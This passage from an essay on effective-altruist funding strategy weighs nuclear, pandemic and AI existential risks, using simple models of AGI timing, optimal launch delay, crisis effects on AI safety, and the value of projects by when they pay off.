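However, a new vaccine must go through trials, manufacture and distribution before it protects anyone, whereas a theorem is finished once somebody has checked the proof. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can invent things, but we can learn little from them about how quickly people will use its inventions. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, partly because of clinical trials.

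Some people think that caution and regulation will slow AI's spread wherever mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this example while arguing against their view. One bad tool doesn't show that much better systems would spread slowly. A superintelligence might also be persuasive enough to change politics, or find solutions that nobody has imagined.

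But the funder should at least allow for some delay between the arrival of AGI and the end of the danger. If AGI arrives in five years and takes another ten to make the world safe, the danger lasts fifteen years. At 0.2% a year, the total risk is 3.0%, and about two-thirds of it comes after AGI. Some of the projects that seemed to lose their value, such as a vaccine factory that opens in year seven, would then be useful.

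### Whether to wait for a safer AGI

AGI brings a step risk of its own, and extra time for safety research might make that risk smaller. Developers may therefore have reason not to build AGI as soon as possible, even if it would end the other dangers.

Suppose AGI would have a 60% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it arrived in 2030 and a 50% chance if it arrived in 2050, and that it would end all other existential risks if it went well. With AGI in 2030, humanity has a 40% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. With AGI in 2050, the chance is 50% multiplied by the chance that nothing else causes one first. Since 50% × 80% is 40%, waiting is worthwhile only if other causes pose less than a 20% risk over those 20 years.

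That threshold corresponds to 1.1% a year. At 0.2% a year, the risk over 20 years is 3.9%, and waiting raises humanity's chances from 40% to 48%. Ord's estimates are lower still. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* combines his figures for engineered pandemics and other new technologies into a risk of about 8% a century, which is 1.7% over 20 years if spread evenly.

However, waiting reduces the total risk only if it makes AGI noticeably safer. If twenty years of research would only lower q from 20% to 19%, other causes would have to pose less than a 1.2% risk for waiting to be worthwhile, and even Ord's figures are higher. The 2022 report assumes much faster progress. It offers what it calls a very uncertain guess that AGI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point.

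The order in which dangerous technologies arrive also matters. If AGI came first and went well, it could protect people from whatever came next. If it came last, people would have to survive the other technologies without its help and then survive AGI. This is a reason to want AGI early, but hurrying it leaves less time for alignment. Slowing down the other dangerous technologies would put AGI first without losing that time.

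### The best time to launch

*Superintelligence* and the 2022 report leave open exactly how long to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a rule for this. If AGI arrives after t years and has a chance q(t) of causing a catastrophe by then, humanity's chance of coming through is

exp(−λt) × (1 − q(t))

Waiting is worthwhile for as long as each extra year raises 1 − q by a larger proportion than λ. If q shrinks at a constant rate α, the best time to launch is when

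q = λ/(λ + α)

In the paper's example, the background risk is 0.1% a year and q falls by 10% a year, so the best time to launch AGI is when q is about 1%. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, the best time is when q is about 2%. In the second case, a funder who puts q at 20% today would want to delay AGI by about 23 years, which would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 94%.

Reducing the earlier risks makes it safer to wait. If a programme halved the background risk to 0.1% a year, the best wait would be 30 years instead of 23, and the chance of surviving would rise by two points to 96%. The increase would come partly from fewer wars and partly from a safer AGI.

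Governments may not be so patient. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch AGI once q fell to 9%, which is far too early for humanity as a whole. The paper therefore suggests that sharing safety techniques could increase existential risk by encouraging such a government to launch. This worry is easy to overstate, because in the model the same government would eventually launch at 9% anyway. A technique that cut q to 5% would do harm only if someone else would otherwise have launched first, and more safely.

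### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom asks what would be best for people who already exist, and his conclusion is much less favorable to waiting. About 170,000 of these people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

In the simplest version of the model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they have about 1,400, which is how long they would live if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately therefore increases life expectancy if

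(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever q is below about 97%. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually no more than a single-digit number of years. Launching early makes more sense if safety progress is very fast, because little soon remains to fix, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many versions, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn the most about safety during that pause because they would have the real system to study.

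The difference between these delays and the 23 years in the last example comes mostly from which deaths count. An average of 40 remaining years means a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than ten times the 0.2% risk of losing humanity's whole future. If q falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is when q is about 19%, so a funder who puts q at 20% today would want to launch within a year.

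Bostrom doesn't present this as advice for someone who cares about later generations, and it is hard to read it that way. According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom originally planned to include an analysis of existential risk but left it for future work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still finds the paper's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though he is 58 and, by Bostrom's reasoning, older people should be keener than younger ones to see AGI soon, other things being equal.

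In the model, medical progress that people might achieve without superintelligence also counts as a benefit of superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer AGI if everyone became confident that other research would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Narrower AI systems might provide some of that research, and perhaps some of the defences against pandemics, without the full step risk.

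### How much delay is realistic

These calculations assume that people can choose when AGI arrives, but so far people have hardly changed the date. At the end of November, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed a training run (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was six weeks, and the company's other research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. At a risk of 0.2% a year, three extra days add about 1 in 60,000 to the chance of an earlier catastrophe.

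Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for AI research. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. If the company kept the wait in place throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei has proposed for the whole industry, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

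Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AGI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because making the risk very small would take many years. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

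A delay that long would make the nuclear grant more valuable. If AGI would otherwise arrive in three years, waiting until 2040 would raise p from 0.6% to about 2.8%, again at 0.2% a year. Humanity's chances would still improve if the extra time lowered q from 20% to below 18.2%. The grant would then address more than four times as much risk, and the future it protected would be more likely to go well.

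## How earlier risks and the arrival of AGI affect each other

So far, the two-stage model has treated p, the chance of an earlier catastrophe, and q, the chance of an AI catastrophe, as independent, so a grant could lower one without changing the other. But AI could help start a war, and a war could change who builds AGI and how carefully. If these links are strong, preventing a nuclear war would also make AGI safer.

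### The bottleneck argument

The case for working only on AI has a stronger version, which leaves these links out. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, who reject it, give it roughly these premises:

1. The value of the future passes through the AI transition, and work on other causes has no significant effect on the future apart from it.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to make the transition go well.
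3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, makes it go well.

If all three are true, a nuclear grant would achieve almost nothing even if the best AI projects were already fully funded.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because humanity must reach a bottleneck before it can pass through it. In the original example, nearly all the value lies beyond AGI, yet lowering p by one percentage point is still worth 8.01, compared with 9.8 for lowering q by the same amount.

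The first premise treats the arrival of AGI as a single event that goes either very well or very badly. AI might instead bring many changes, at different times and places. Research on how to build clinics in a poor country would be wasted if AI transformed medicine there next year, but could be very useful if that took twenty years. But people who expect an AI to improve itself rapidly into a superintelligence expect something close to a single event.

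Suppose the total danger from AI is still 20% but comes in ten equal stages. A nuclear war halfway through would destroy the future after humanity had already survived half the danger, so F would be 894 instead of 800. Preventing wars would remain valuable well after the first systems that people call AGI arrive.

A catastrophe after AGI could also set technology back by a century or more. The survivors' descendants would eventually have to build AGI again and face its risks a second time. Some longtermists call this added danger *Sisyphus risk*. If each attempt carries a 10% risk and there is a 10% chance of such a setback after the first, Sisyphus risk adds about 0.9 percentage points to the total risk.

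That calculation depends on what the first 10% means. If the outcome of each attempt at AGI is random, the second attempt is as dangerous as the first. But if the 10% reflects our ignorance about whether alignment is easy, surviving once is strong evidence that it is, and a second attempt should be safer, although the survivors might have lost the knowledge that made the first attempt work.

Bertrand Russell's failed forecast about nuclear weapons, which UnHerd traces to the 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, allowed for only a few extreme outcomes, as the first premise does. UnHerd suggests that Russell missed such things as divine providence and the strength of conservatism, but luck seems at least as good an explanation. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) mentions Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who helped avert an accidental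 nuclear war. If luck prevented a nuclear war, Russell's forecast was less foolish than it looks.

The third premise seems the weakest. Work on pandemics can build the monitoring systems and international contacts that governments would need in an AI emergency, and better relations between nuclear powers would make it easier to agree on limits to AI. Direct AI work can also do harm. For example, people worried about AI risk helped found and fund companies that sped up AI development.

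Still, it would be suspiciously convenient if AGI gave everyone a new reason to continue what they were already doing. Although peace would help, a funder needs some idea of how large the effect is before treating a nuclear project as a good AI project.

### How AI could raise the earlier risks

In May 2023, an entry in an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy put the chance of an AGI-related existential catastrophe at about 12%, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. Half of this risk came from people losing control of an AGI, and the rest from routes in which people keep control, including nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse or more likely.

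The entrants started from Metaculus forecasts, which gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurred, an AI failure would be the cause. They multiplied these to get a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe, then divided by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get about a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe given AGI by that date.

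The entrants then drew a tree of scenarios that differed in how fiercely developers competed, how fast AI improved, whether one system or several dominated, and whether the systems were aligned. For each scenario, they guessed how likely loss of control was and whether humanity could recover. By their estimates, loss of control caused 35% of the catastrophes, but about 63% of those were permanent, compared with 35% of the others. Loss of control and the other causes therefore contributed almost equally to existential risk.

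Nearly every number in the tree is a guess, as the entrants acknowledge. Forecasters might also well count a nuclear war that AI helped to start as a nuclear war, not an AI failure. If so, the 26% that the entry starts from would consist mostly of loss of control, and the entry would assign too much of it to other routes. Some of the 6% would also come after AGI, too late to count as an earlier risk. The estimate is a good reason to look for these routes, but a poor measure of how likely they are.

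There is now more evidence about biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. Some developers added safeguards to recent models because they couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The effect on the risk remains very uncertain, since an attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

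*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, finds a similar gap. In one study, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet, but the evidence that AI helps with physical laboratory work is mixed. Experts have underestimated the pace of progress in this field. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey in which 46 specialists predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but later tests found that it already had.

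By spreading the knowledge needed for attacks, AI could make some defences more valuable. Suppose an attack requires both knowledge and materials, and controls on materials stop half of all attempts. If AI gave ten times as many would-be attackers the knowledge, the same controls would prevent ten times as many attacks.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely by giving countries something new to fight over. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) imagines a country that is losing the race to superintelligence and starts a war out of fear. The war escalates, smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight that crops need, and the world's population soon falls below a billion. Official talks between the United States and China about AI standards might lower both this risk and the risk of misaligned AI. Sabotaging a rival's AI project might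 allow more time for safety research but make war more likely.

If the race to AGI creates much of the danger, a short wait for AGI lowers the value of reducing that danger by less than it seemed to. With a constant yearly risk, the nuclear grant was about one-sixth as valuable if AGI was five years away as it was if AGI was thirty years away. But the risk might instead be 0.2% a year until the last two years before AGI, and then 2% a year. In that case, halving it throughout would remove 2.2 percentage points of risk if AGI were five years away and 4.5, only about twice as much, if it were thirty years away.

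### How a crisis could change AGI

Wars have often sped up the development of dangerous technology. The Second World War produced the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 130,000 people, and later conflicts led India and Pakistan to develop nuclear weapons. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects war to speed up AGI too, because governments at war invest heavily, take more risks to be first and find it harder to cooperate. In 2013 it assumed that governments would probably build or control AGI. Companies are building it now, but a government at war could take them over.

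A sufficiently destructive war would instead slow AI development, which needs chip factories, data centres and reliable electricity. A nuclear war could destroy all of these. The delay might change which country reaches AGI first. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* considers a world in which AI research becomes fully automated only by the end of 2035. The United States would probably still lead in that world, but there would be a substantial chance that China did. Governments would also have longer to prepare than if full automation came soon, when no binding international agreements would be in place.

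Those extra years might not give researchers more time for safety work. In an earlier example, q fell by 10% a year because researchers made progress, and at that rate a ten-year delay would take it from 20% to about 7%. But a nuclear war might kill many of those researchers and leave the rest struggling to find food. After ten years, q could easily still be 20%, or higher if the war's survivors trusted each other less.

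Nick Beckstead thinks the harm is more likely to dominate. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), he argues that catastrophes killing hundreds of millions of people could threaten humanity's long-run future about as much as direct extinction does, with AI as a possible exception. He reasons that such catastrophes are much more likely than extinction, and that nobody understands the scientific and political progress of recent centuries well enough to be sure it would resume. Good science depends on skills people learn from one another and on institutions that support them. He would rather have capable scientists in open societies develop a superintelligence than less thoughtful ones under an authoritarian regime in a violent world.

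One reply is that a catastrophe might serve as a warning, or might delay technology more than it delayed moral and political progress. One commenter, Colin Rust, pointed out that the Black Death is usually thought to have helped the survivors in Western Europe, where wages rose and serfdom declined. Another, Soeren Mindermann, suggested that a disaster caused by poor coordination might teach people to coordinate, and that the institutions that eventually have to manage AGI could improve with extra time.

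Beckstead answered on the GiveWell blog that people learn rather specific lessons. People cite the 1918 flu to argue for preparing for pandemics, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. The Black Death also came before the period of rapid progress, so it isn't evidence that such progress would survive a similar shock. These points are reasonable, but they do more to weaken the hopeful examples than to show that the overall effect would be bad.

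### Better or worse survivors

The values of the society that eventually builds AGI may matter as much as its technical skill. MacAskill expects people to be less cooperative, trusting and open-minded after a catastrophe. He also thinks that the world is unusually democratic today, and that history would therefore probably turn out worse if it restarted from a low point.

OscarD thinks this is too confident. A nuclear winter would probably do least damage in places such as Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. Ruthless people might do well for a few months by looting, but cooperative communities may do better over several years. Democracies also tend to grow faster in the long run, so they might be the ones to rebuild industry and spread across the world. OscarD had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compile a list of 74 major civilisations, and found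 about four independent origins of democracy among them. OscarD calls this weak evidence. It mainly suggests that democracy is rare but has not depended entirely on ancient Greece.

Even if good values would return eventually, AGI might arrive first. A commenter called Denkenberger warned that a temporary decline could shape the values people give to AGI, which might then make them permanent. This matters more if the catastrophe sets technology back only a little. AGI that arrives fifteen years after a war may be controlled by the people who fought it, whereas two centuries of rebuilding may give politics time to recover.

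A 2013 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk tentatively argued that even people who care only about reducing suffering should oppose catastrophes such as nuclear war, because more conflict would make AGI less humane. A 2015 note reversed this conclusion for earlier risks, because the author had come to think that some of them, such as malicious biotechnology, were fairly likely to cause extinction relative to their chance of causing only chaos. Extinction would stop people from spreading suffering through space, so on this view preventing it no longer looked good. Most people would reject a moral view that counts only suffering, but a change in one empirical estimate was enough to reverse the verdict.

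### When the two risks are linked

We can add these effects to the two-stage model by letting q depend on whether there has been an earlier crisis. Let q₀ be the chance of an AI catastrophe without a crisis, and q₁ the chance after a crisis from which humanity recovers. As before, s is the share of crises that permanently end humanity's prospects, and F is the expected value of the future without a crisis. Lowering p by d is then worth

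d[N + sF + (1 − s)(q₁ − q₀)(W − X)]

The first two terms, N and sF, are the same as before. The third is the harm a crisis does by making AGI more dangerous. It is zero if q₁ and q₀ are equal, and negative if a crisis would make AGI safer.

Suppose s is 0.01, N is 1, W is 1,000, X is 0 and q₀ is 0.2, so that F is 800. If a nuclear war would raise the AI risk from 20% to 25%, lowering p by one percentage point is worth about 0.59. Of this, 0.01 comes from the direct loss and 0.08 from the chance that the war ends everything. The other 0.50, about fifty times the direct loss, comes from the war's effect on the AI risk.

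| AI risk after a crisis (q₁) | One point off p |
|---|---|
| 7% | −1.20 |
| 19% | −0.01 |
| 20% | 0.09 |
| 21% | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.59 |
| 100% | 8.01 |

Small changes in q₁ have a large effect on the grant's value. If a war would raise the AI risk by one percentage point, the grant is worth about twice as much as it would be if the war didn't affect that risk. If the war would lower the risk by one point, the grant's total value is slightly negative. The 7% in the first row is the hopeful case, in which a war delays AGI by ten years and safety research continues as normal.

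The indeterminacy argument can therefore apply even without doubts about whether life after AGI would be good, which the earlier version relied on. Here F is firmly positive, and the funder may be certain that extinction would be terrible. But if the funder's evidence is consistent with any q₁ from 19% to 25%, maximality still doesn't rank the nuclear grant above doing nothing. Nobody has a good way of estimating q₁ to within a percentage point.

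Even with this link, the nuclear grant may still rank below work that reduces the AI risk directly. Lowering the AI risk by one percentage point, whether or not there is a crisis first, is worth about 10. Lowering p by a point is worth 0.59 in this example, and it couldn't be worth more than 8.01 even if a war made an AI catastrophe certain. At 0.59, the nuclear grant would rank higher only if lowering p by a point cost less than about one-seventeenth as much as lowering the AI risk by a point.

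The funder may be able to narrow the range by asking what sort of crisis is likely. A war over AI would probably leave the survivors with less trust and a stronger motive to race, so long as they could still build data centres. A long industrial collapse might make AGI safer, but it is harder to see how such a war would. A limited war is also more likely than a collapse, which is some reason, though not a conclusive one, to expect q₁ to be above q₀.

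Even someone who reached the opposite conclusion should not hope for a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that people should never support catastrophes, even if the long-run effects looked good, because so many others care deeply about preventing them. Governments could also gain the extra time for safety research by agreeing to slow AI down, without the risk of a war killing the researchers.

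## Choosing projects by when they pay off

A funder who has decided how much weight to give nuclear war still has to pick a project, and some projects take much longer than others to reduce the risk. A hotline between governments might be running within a year, while a disarmament campaign might take a generation. If AGI arrives in ten years and changes everything, the hotline will have had nine years to prevent a war, and the campaign will have achieved very little.

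*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* urges people in every field to check whether their projects would still make sense if AI reshaped the world within 10 to 15 years. One reader replied that this favours early warning of pandemics over major cuts in nuclear arsenals, which tend to be slow. The same reader would give less priority to some slow projects against pandemics, such as installing air filtration in most buildings, so on this view a project's speed matters more than which catastrophe it addresses.

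### The calculation

To value a project, start with the good it would do each year if AGI never arrived. Multiply each year's benefit by the chance that AGI has not overtaken the project by then, and add up the results. Then add any benefit that you expect to last beyond AGI:

value = b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + … + L

Here b₁ is the benefit in the first year, S₁ is the chance that AGI has not overtaken the project by the end of that year, and L is the lasting benefit. AGI overtakes a project if it solves the project's problem or changes the world so much that the project stops working.

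Each benefit counts in the year the project prevents the harm. If a warning system stops a pandemic in 2029, the full benefit to the people it saves counts in 2029, even though they may live long after AGI. So does any increase in humanity's chance of reaching a good future, if the funder can estimate its value.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already, and that it makes other projects irrelevant as soon as it does. A project that pays off in two years then has an 81% chance of still mattering, so it loses about a fifth of its expected value. One that pays off in thirty years has only a 4% chance and loses nearly all of it.

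Suppose two proposals cost $20 million each, with benefits invented for illustration. A pandemic early-warning system takes two years to build, then produces 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years before becoming obsolete. An arms reduction campaign produces nothing for 20 years, then 5 units a year for another 20.

| Chance of AGI each year | AGI more likely than not by | Early-warning system | Arms reduction campaign |
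|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | year 14 | 6.9 | 21.8 |
| 10% | year 7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 30% | year 2 | 1.1 | 0.01 |

Without AGI, the campaign would be worth ten times as much as the warning system. At 10% a year they are about equal, and at 30% the campaign is worth almost nothing. The 5% row is fairly close to Ord's forecast for the next decade or so, and the 30% row is closer to the view that AGI is two or three years away.

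Replacing the whole distribution with a single date would be a mistake. At 5% a year, a funder who planned for AGI in year 14 would value the campaign at zero instead of 21.8. Averaging the yearly chances is nearly as bad. If the funder gives equal credence to the 5% and 30% rows, the campaign is worth the average of 21.8 and 0.01, which is 10.9. Using the average chance of 17.5% a year would give only 0.5, because nearly all of the campaign's value comes from the possibility that AGI is late, and averaging the chances makes that possibility seem much less likely than it is.

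In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book, which needs about five years to have much influence. Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. People tend to imagine a much larger loss when they picture their work coming out too late. Ord guesses that if the option that seems best before accounting for AI takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be best about half the time after accounting for AI.

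The table probably understates the value of slow projects, because AGI may take time to make them unnecessary. If that took ten years, the 10% row would change to 9.7 for the warning system and 13.8 for the campaign. The funder therefore needs to forecast when AGI will make each project unnecessary, which may be long after AGI arrives.

### Benefits that outlast AGI

The table also assumes that L is zero, but L can matter more than everything else for a slow project. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a project's benefits would continue regardless of AGI. At 10% a year, this raises the warning system's value from 4.7 to 5.0 but doubles the campaign's, from 4.8 to 9.6.

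So a defender of the campaign needs a good reason to think its effects would last. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, an essay from Rethink Priorities, borrows the phrase "levers that reach across the paradigm shift" for work with lasting effects. The paradigm shift is the point at which AI has changed the world so much that our present assumptions about how to influence it fail. A lever is a way of influencing the world, and most of our current ones would probably stop working at that point. For example, a restaurant chain's promise to buy only cage-free eggs achieves nothing once the chain has closed or people have stopped keeping hens.

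We can count on a project to improve the world after AGI only if its effects will last that long and we can tell now that they will be good. Lasting effects can also be harmful. For example, a law that obliges a government to buy surplus meat might survive AGI and keep factory farms running after everyone had stopped eating meat.

The Rethink Priorities essay gives the example of advocacy for animals that also makes future AI systems treat animals better. If there would otherwise be far more farmed animals after AGI than today, the prospect of AGI makes this advocacy more valuable. But the advocacy helps by changing the AI systems themselves. It is harder to find work that would predictably improve the world after AGI without affecting how AGI arrives.

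In 2021, Michael Aird put this question to Ajeya Cotra, who had written a well-known forecast of AI timelines. If AI transforms the world between 2050 and 2060, could work on how institutions make decisions improve life after 2060, other than by making the years before then go better? Aird was inclined to think that some work could. People who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before the Industrial Revolution did good that lasted through it, and not by changing how industrialisation happened.

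Cotra replied that she hadn't thought deeply about this, but her first intuition was that technology that can lock in values is the best reason to expect predictable effects for more than several hundred years. Her example was space probes that carry instructions for creating digital life and correct any errors in them. She suggested that many people ignore the period after the transition because they expect this technology to follow soon after transformative AI. Aird answered that people tend to treat the best reason as the only reason, and a substantial chance of early lock-in as a certainty. Even so, Aird would put more money into influencing lock-in around the time of the transition than into other ways of improving the world after it.

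The comparison with slavery is encouraging, but we remember the reforms that survived industrialisation and have forgotten many that didn't. Humans also still ran the world after industrialisation, with much the same needs and loyalties as before, and that may not be true after AGI. It seems reasonable to set L at zero unless somebody can explain how a particular effect would last and why it would be good.

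An arms reduction campaign would most plausibly pay off by helping with the transition to AGI. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says the United States and the Soviet Union once needed to prove to each other that they were getting rid of bombers. They sawed the planes in half on the runway and dragged the halves apart so that the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time, and that the United States and China might one day destroy AI chips in matching numbers. If the campaign trained experts in checking that rivals keep their promises, it could help with an AI agreement long before it removed any warheads.

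### Waiting until the effects of AGI are clear

AGI could change what projects cost, what is politically possible, which problems are urgent and what people value. Perhaps the funder should therefore save the money, build skills, and choose a project once conditions have stabilized.

At 10% a year, starting either project three years later reduces its value by 27%, because AGI is more likely to arrive first. What the funder learned in that time would have to increase the value of each dollar spent by 37% to make up for the delay. That is possible if the funder currently knows very little about the options, but it is a lot to expect for a warning system when engineers already understand its design.

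The funder may not learn much by waiting. Ord doubts the uncertainty will go away until the transformation arrives, when only crude and hasty measures will be left. He compares a government that uses uncertainty as an excuse for inaction to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Expertise also decays when work in a field is paused. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* warns that if work stops until some unspecified date, there may be nobody left who knows how to resume it. This has already begun to happen in nuclear policy, where experts left after losing their funding. Funders can save money for later more easily than they can preserve a team that knows how to run a crisis exercise or trace an outbreak.

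Some knowledge should also stay useful whatever AI does. The essay gives the example of knowing what makes chickens suffer. AI might help somebody breed chickens that suffer differently, but people who understood today's chickens would be quicker to see what had changed. Research on how frightened leaders misread each other should stay useful for at least as long as there are human leaders.

Finally, the essay replies that the argument for waiting would stop AI work too, since AI systems and the laws around them will also change. This is partly right. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that different companies could be leading by 2035. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes similar distinctions within AI work. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI research is fully automated by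 2027. Outreach to school students and support for politicians in junior offices are much more useful if full automation comes in 2035 or 2045. Some of this slow work has to start now.

But work on the arrival of AGI, or on a catastrophe that might come first, has to happen before AGI arrives. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for projects that would do most of their good after AGI, such as the vaccine factory that opens in 2045, and it hardly applies to the early-warning system.

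### How organisations have responded

Some organisations have already changed their plans. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on the transition to AGI. It thought AGI was plausible by 2030 and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were in place. It would keep its old material online and still list some jobs outside AI, but do little or no research into other careers. It would assess new projects by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?"

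80,000 Hours called this a bet that might fail, and accepted that other causes would become more neglected as a result. It suggested that someone else might set up a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, and advised people in every field to consider projects that would bring benefits sooner. It has since kept to its view. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) still ranks the challenges from AI as the most pressing in the world, and estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important of them.

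In October 2025 MacAskill made a broader proposal, that effective altruism should adopt the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well. This would include work on the welfare of AI systems, the danger of a small group seizing power, and how space is governed. Work on global health, animals, AI safety and biological risks would continue. He suggested that about 15% of the movement's people should work mainly on the newer areas for now, and 30% or more later. He warned that few organisations in these areas could take people on, so most people would have to do something else first.

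Funding figures are patchy. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for grants in 2025. Of about $34 million, 86% (roughly $29 million) went to AI and 7% (roughly $2.4 million) to biological risks, leaving about $2.4 million for nuclear war and all other causes together. These figures cover only one fund, and the person who sorted the grants looked only briefly at each organisation's website.

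A risk can receive a small share of funding without that share falling. One reader of the Rethink Priorities essay wrote that funding for existential risks other than AI had "fallen dramatically", but gave no figures. Incomplete public records could easily give that impression. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, added a second analysis after learning that the grants database of Open Philanthropy, a very large funder, might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. If half the spending were missing, a funder that had spent the same amount as the year before would seem to have cut its spending by 50%. The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear work is a real loss, but it doesn't show that money is leaving every cause except AI.

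### Whether to spread the money

Another reader of the essay suggested a compromise in which AI reduces the value of other work by perhaps 50 to 90%. The Rethink Priorities researchers replied that no single discount would be right, because AI can also make a project more valuable. In the table, at 10% a year, the warning system loses 53% of its value and the campaign loses 95%, so one discount for all non-AI work would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

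A funder who can't tell which forecast is right may want to spread money across several causes. This hedges against being wrong about when AGI will arrive and what it will do, and it keeps experts in several fields at work. Donors can now do this through Rethink Priorities' new Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks (Moore, 2026, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*).

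Hedging lowers the expected benefit, though. Suppose the funder thinks the 5% and 30% rows are equally likely, and that half the money buys half the benefit. Splitting the $20 million equally is then worth 7.5 in expectation, nearly a third less than the 10.9 from spending it all on the campaign. The split does better if AGI comes early, with 0.56 against 0.01, but people who want to do as much good as possible have no obvious reason to care whether their own grant was among those that worked.

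A funder who cannot justify any particular credence also doesn't automatically have a reason to split funding between the projects. If the yearly chance could be anything from 5% to 30%, maximality doesn't rank either project above the other. But on each of those forecasts, at least one of the projects does as well as the split or better. The split is therefore never uniquely best, and Thornley's rule would forbid it.

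The case for splitting is much stronger when each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If the first $10 million spent on either project produced two-thirds of its benefit, then at 10% a year the split would be worth 6.4, and spending everything on one project would be worth about 4.8. Governments and very large foundations often face diminishing returns like these because they can use up the best opportunities in a field. A donor with $20 million usually doesn't, unless the projects are small.

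Ord thinks a community should divide the work, with some people and organisations specialising in preparing for AGI next year and others in preparing for AGI after 2040. He told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI could arrive first, but would still be the right choice for someone who could do ten times as much good with it as with anything quicker.

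The funder therefore has to look at what others already fund. Ord suspects that the world as a whole does too little to prepare for AGI arriving soon, and that people who already work on AI may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants show how much one funder gives to AI compared with other causes, but not how much of the AI money goes to projects that depend on AGI arriving early. Without that information, the funder can't tell whether another slow project would fill a gap.
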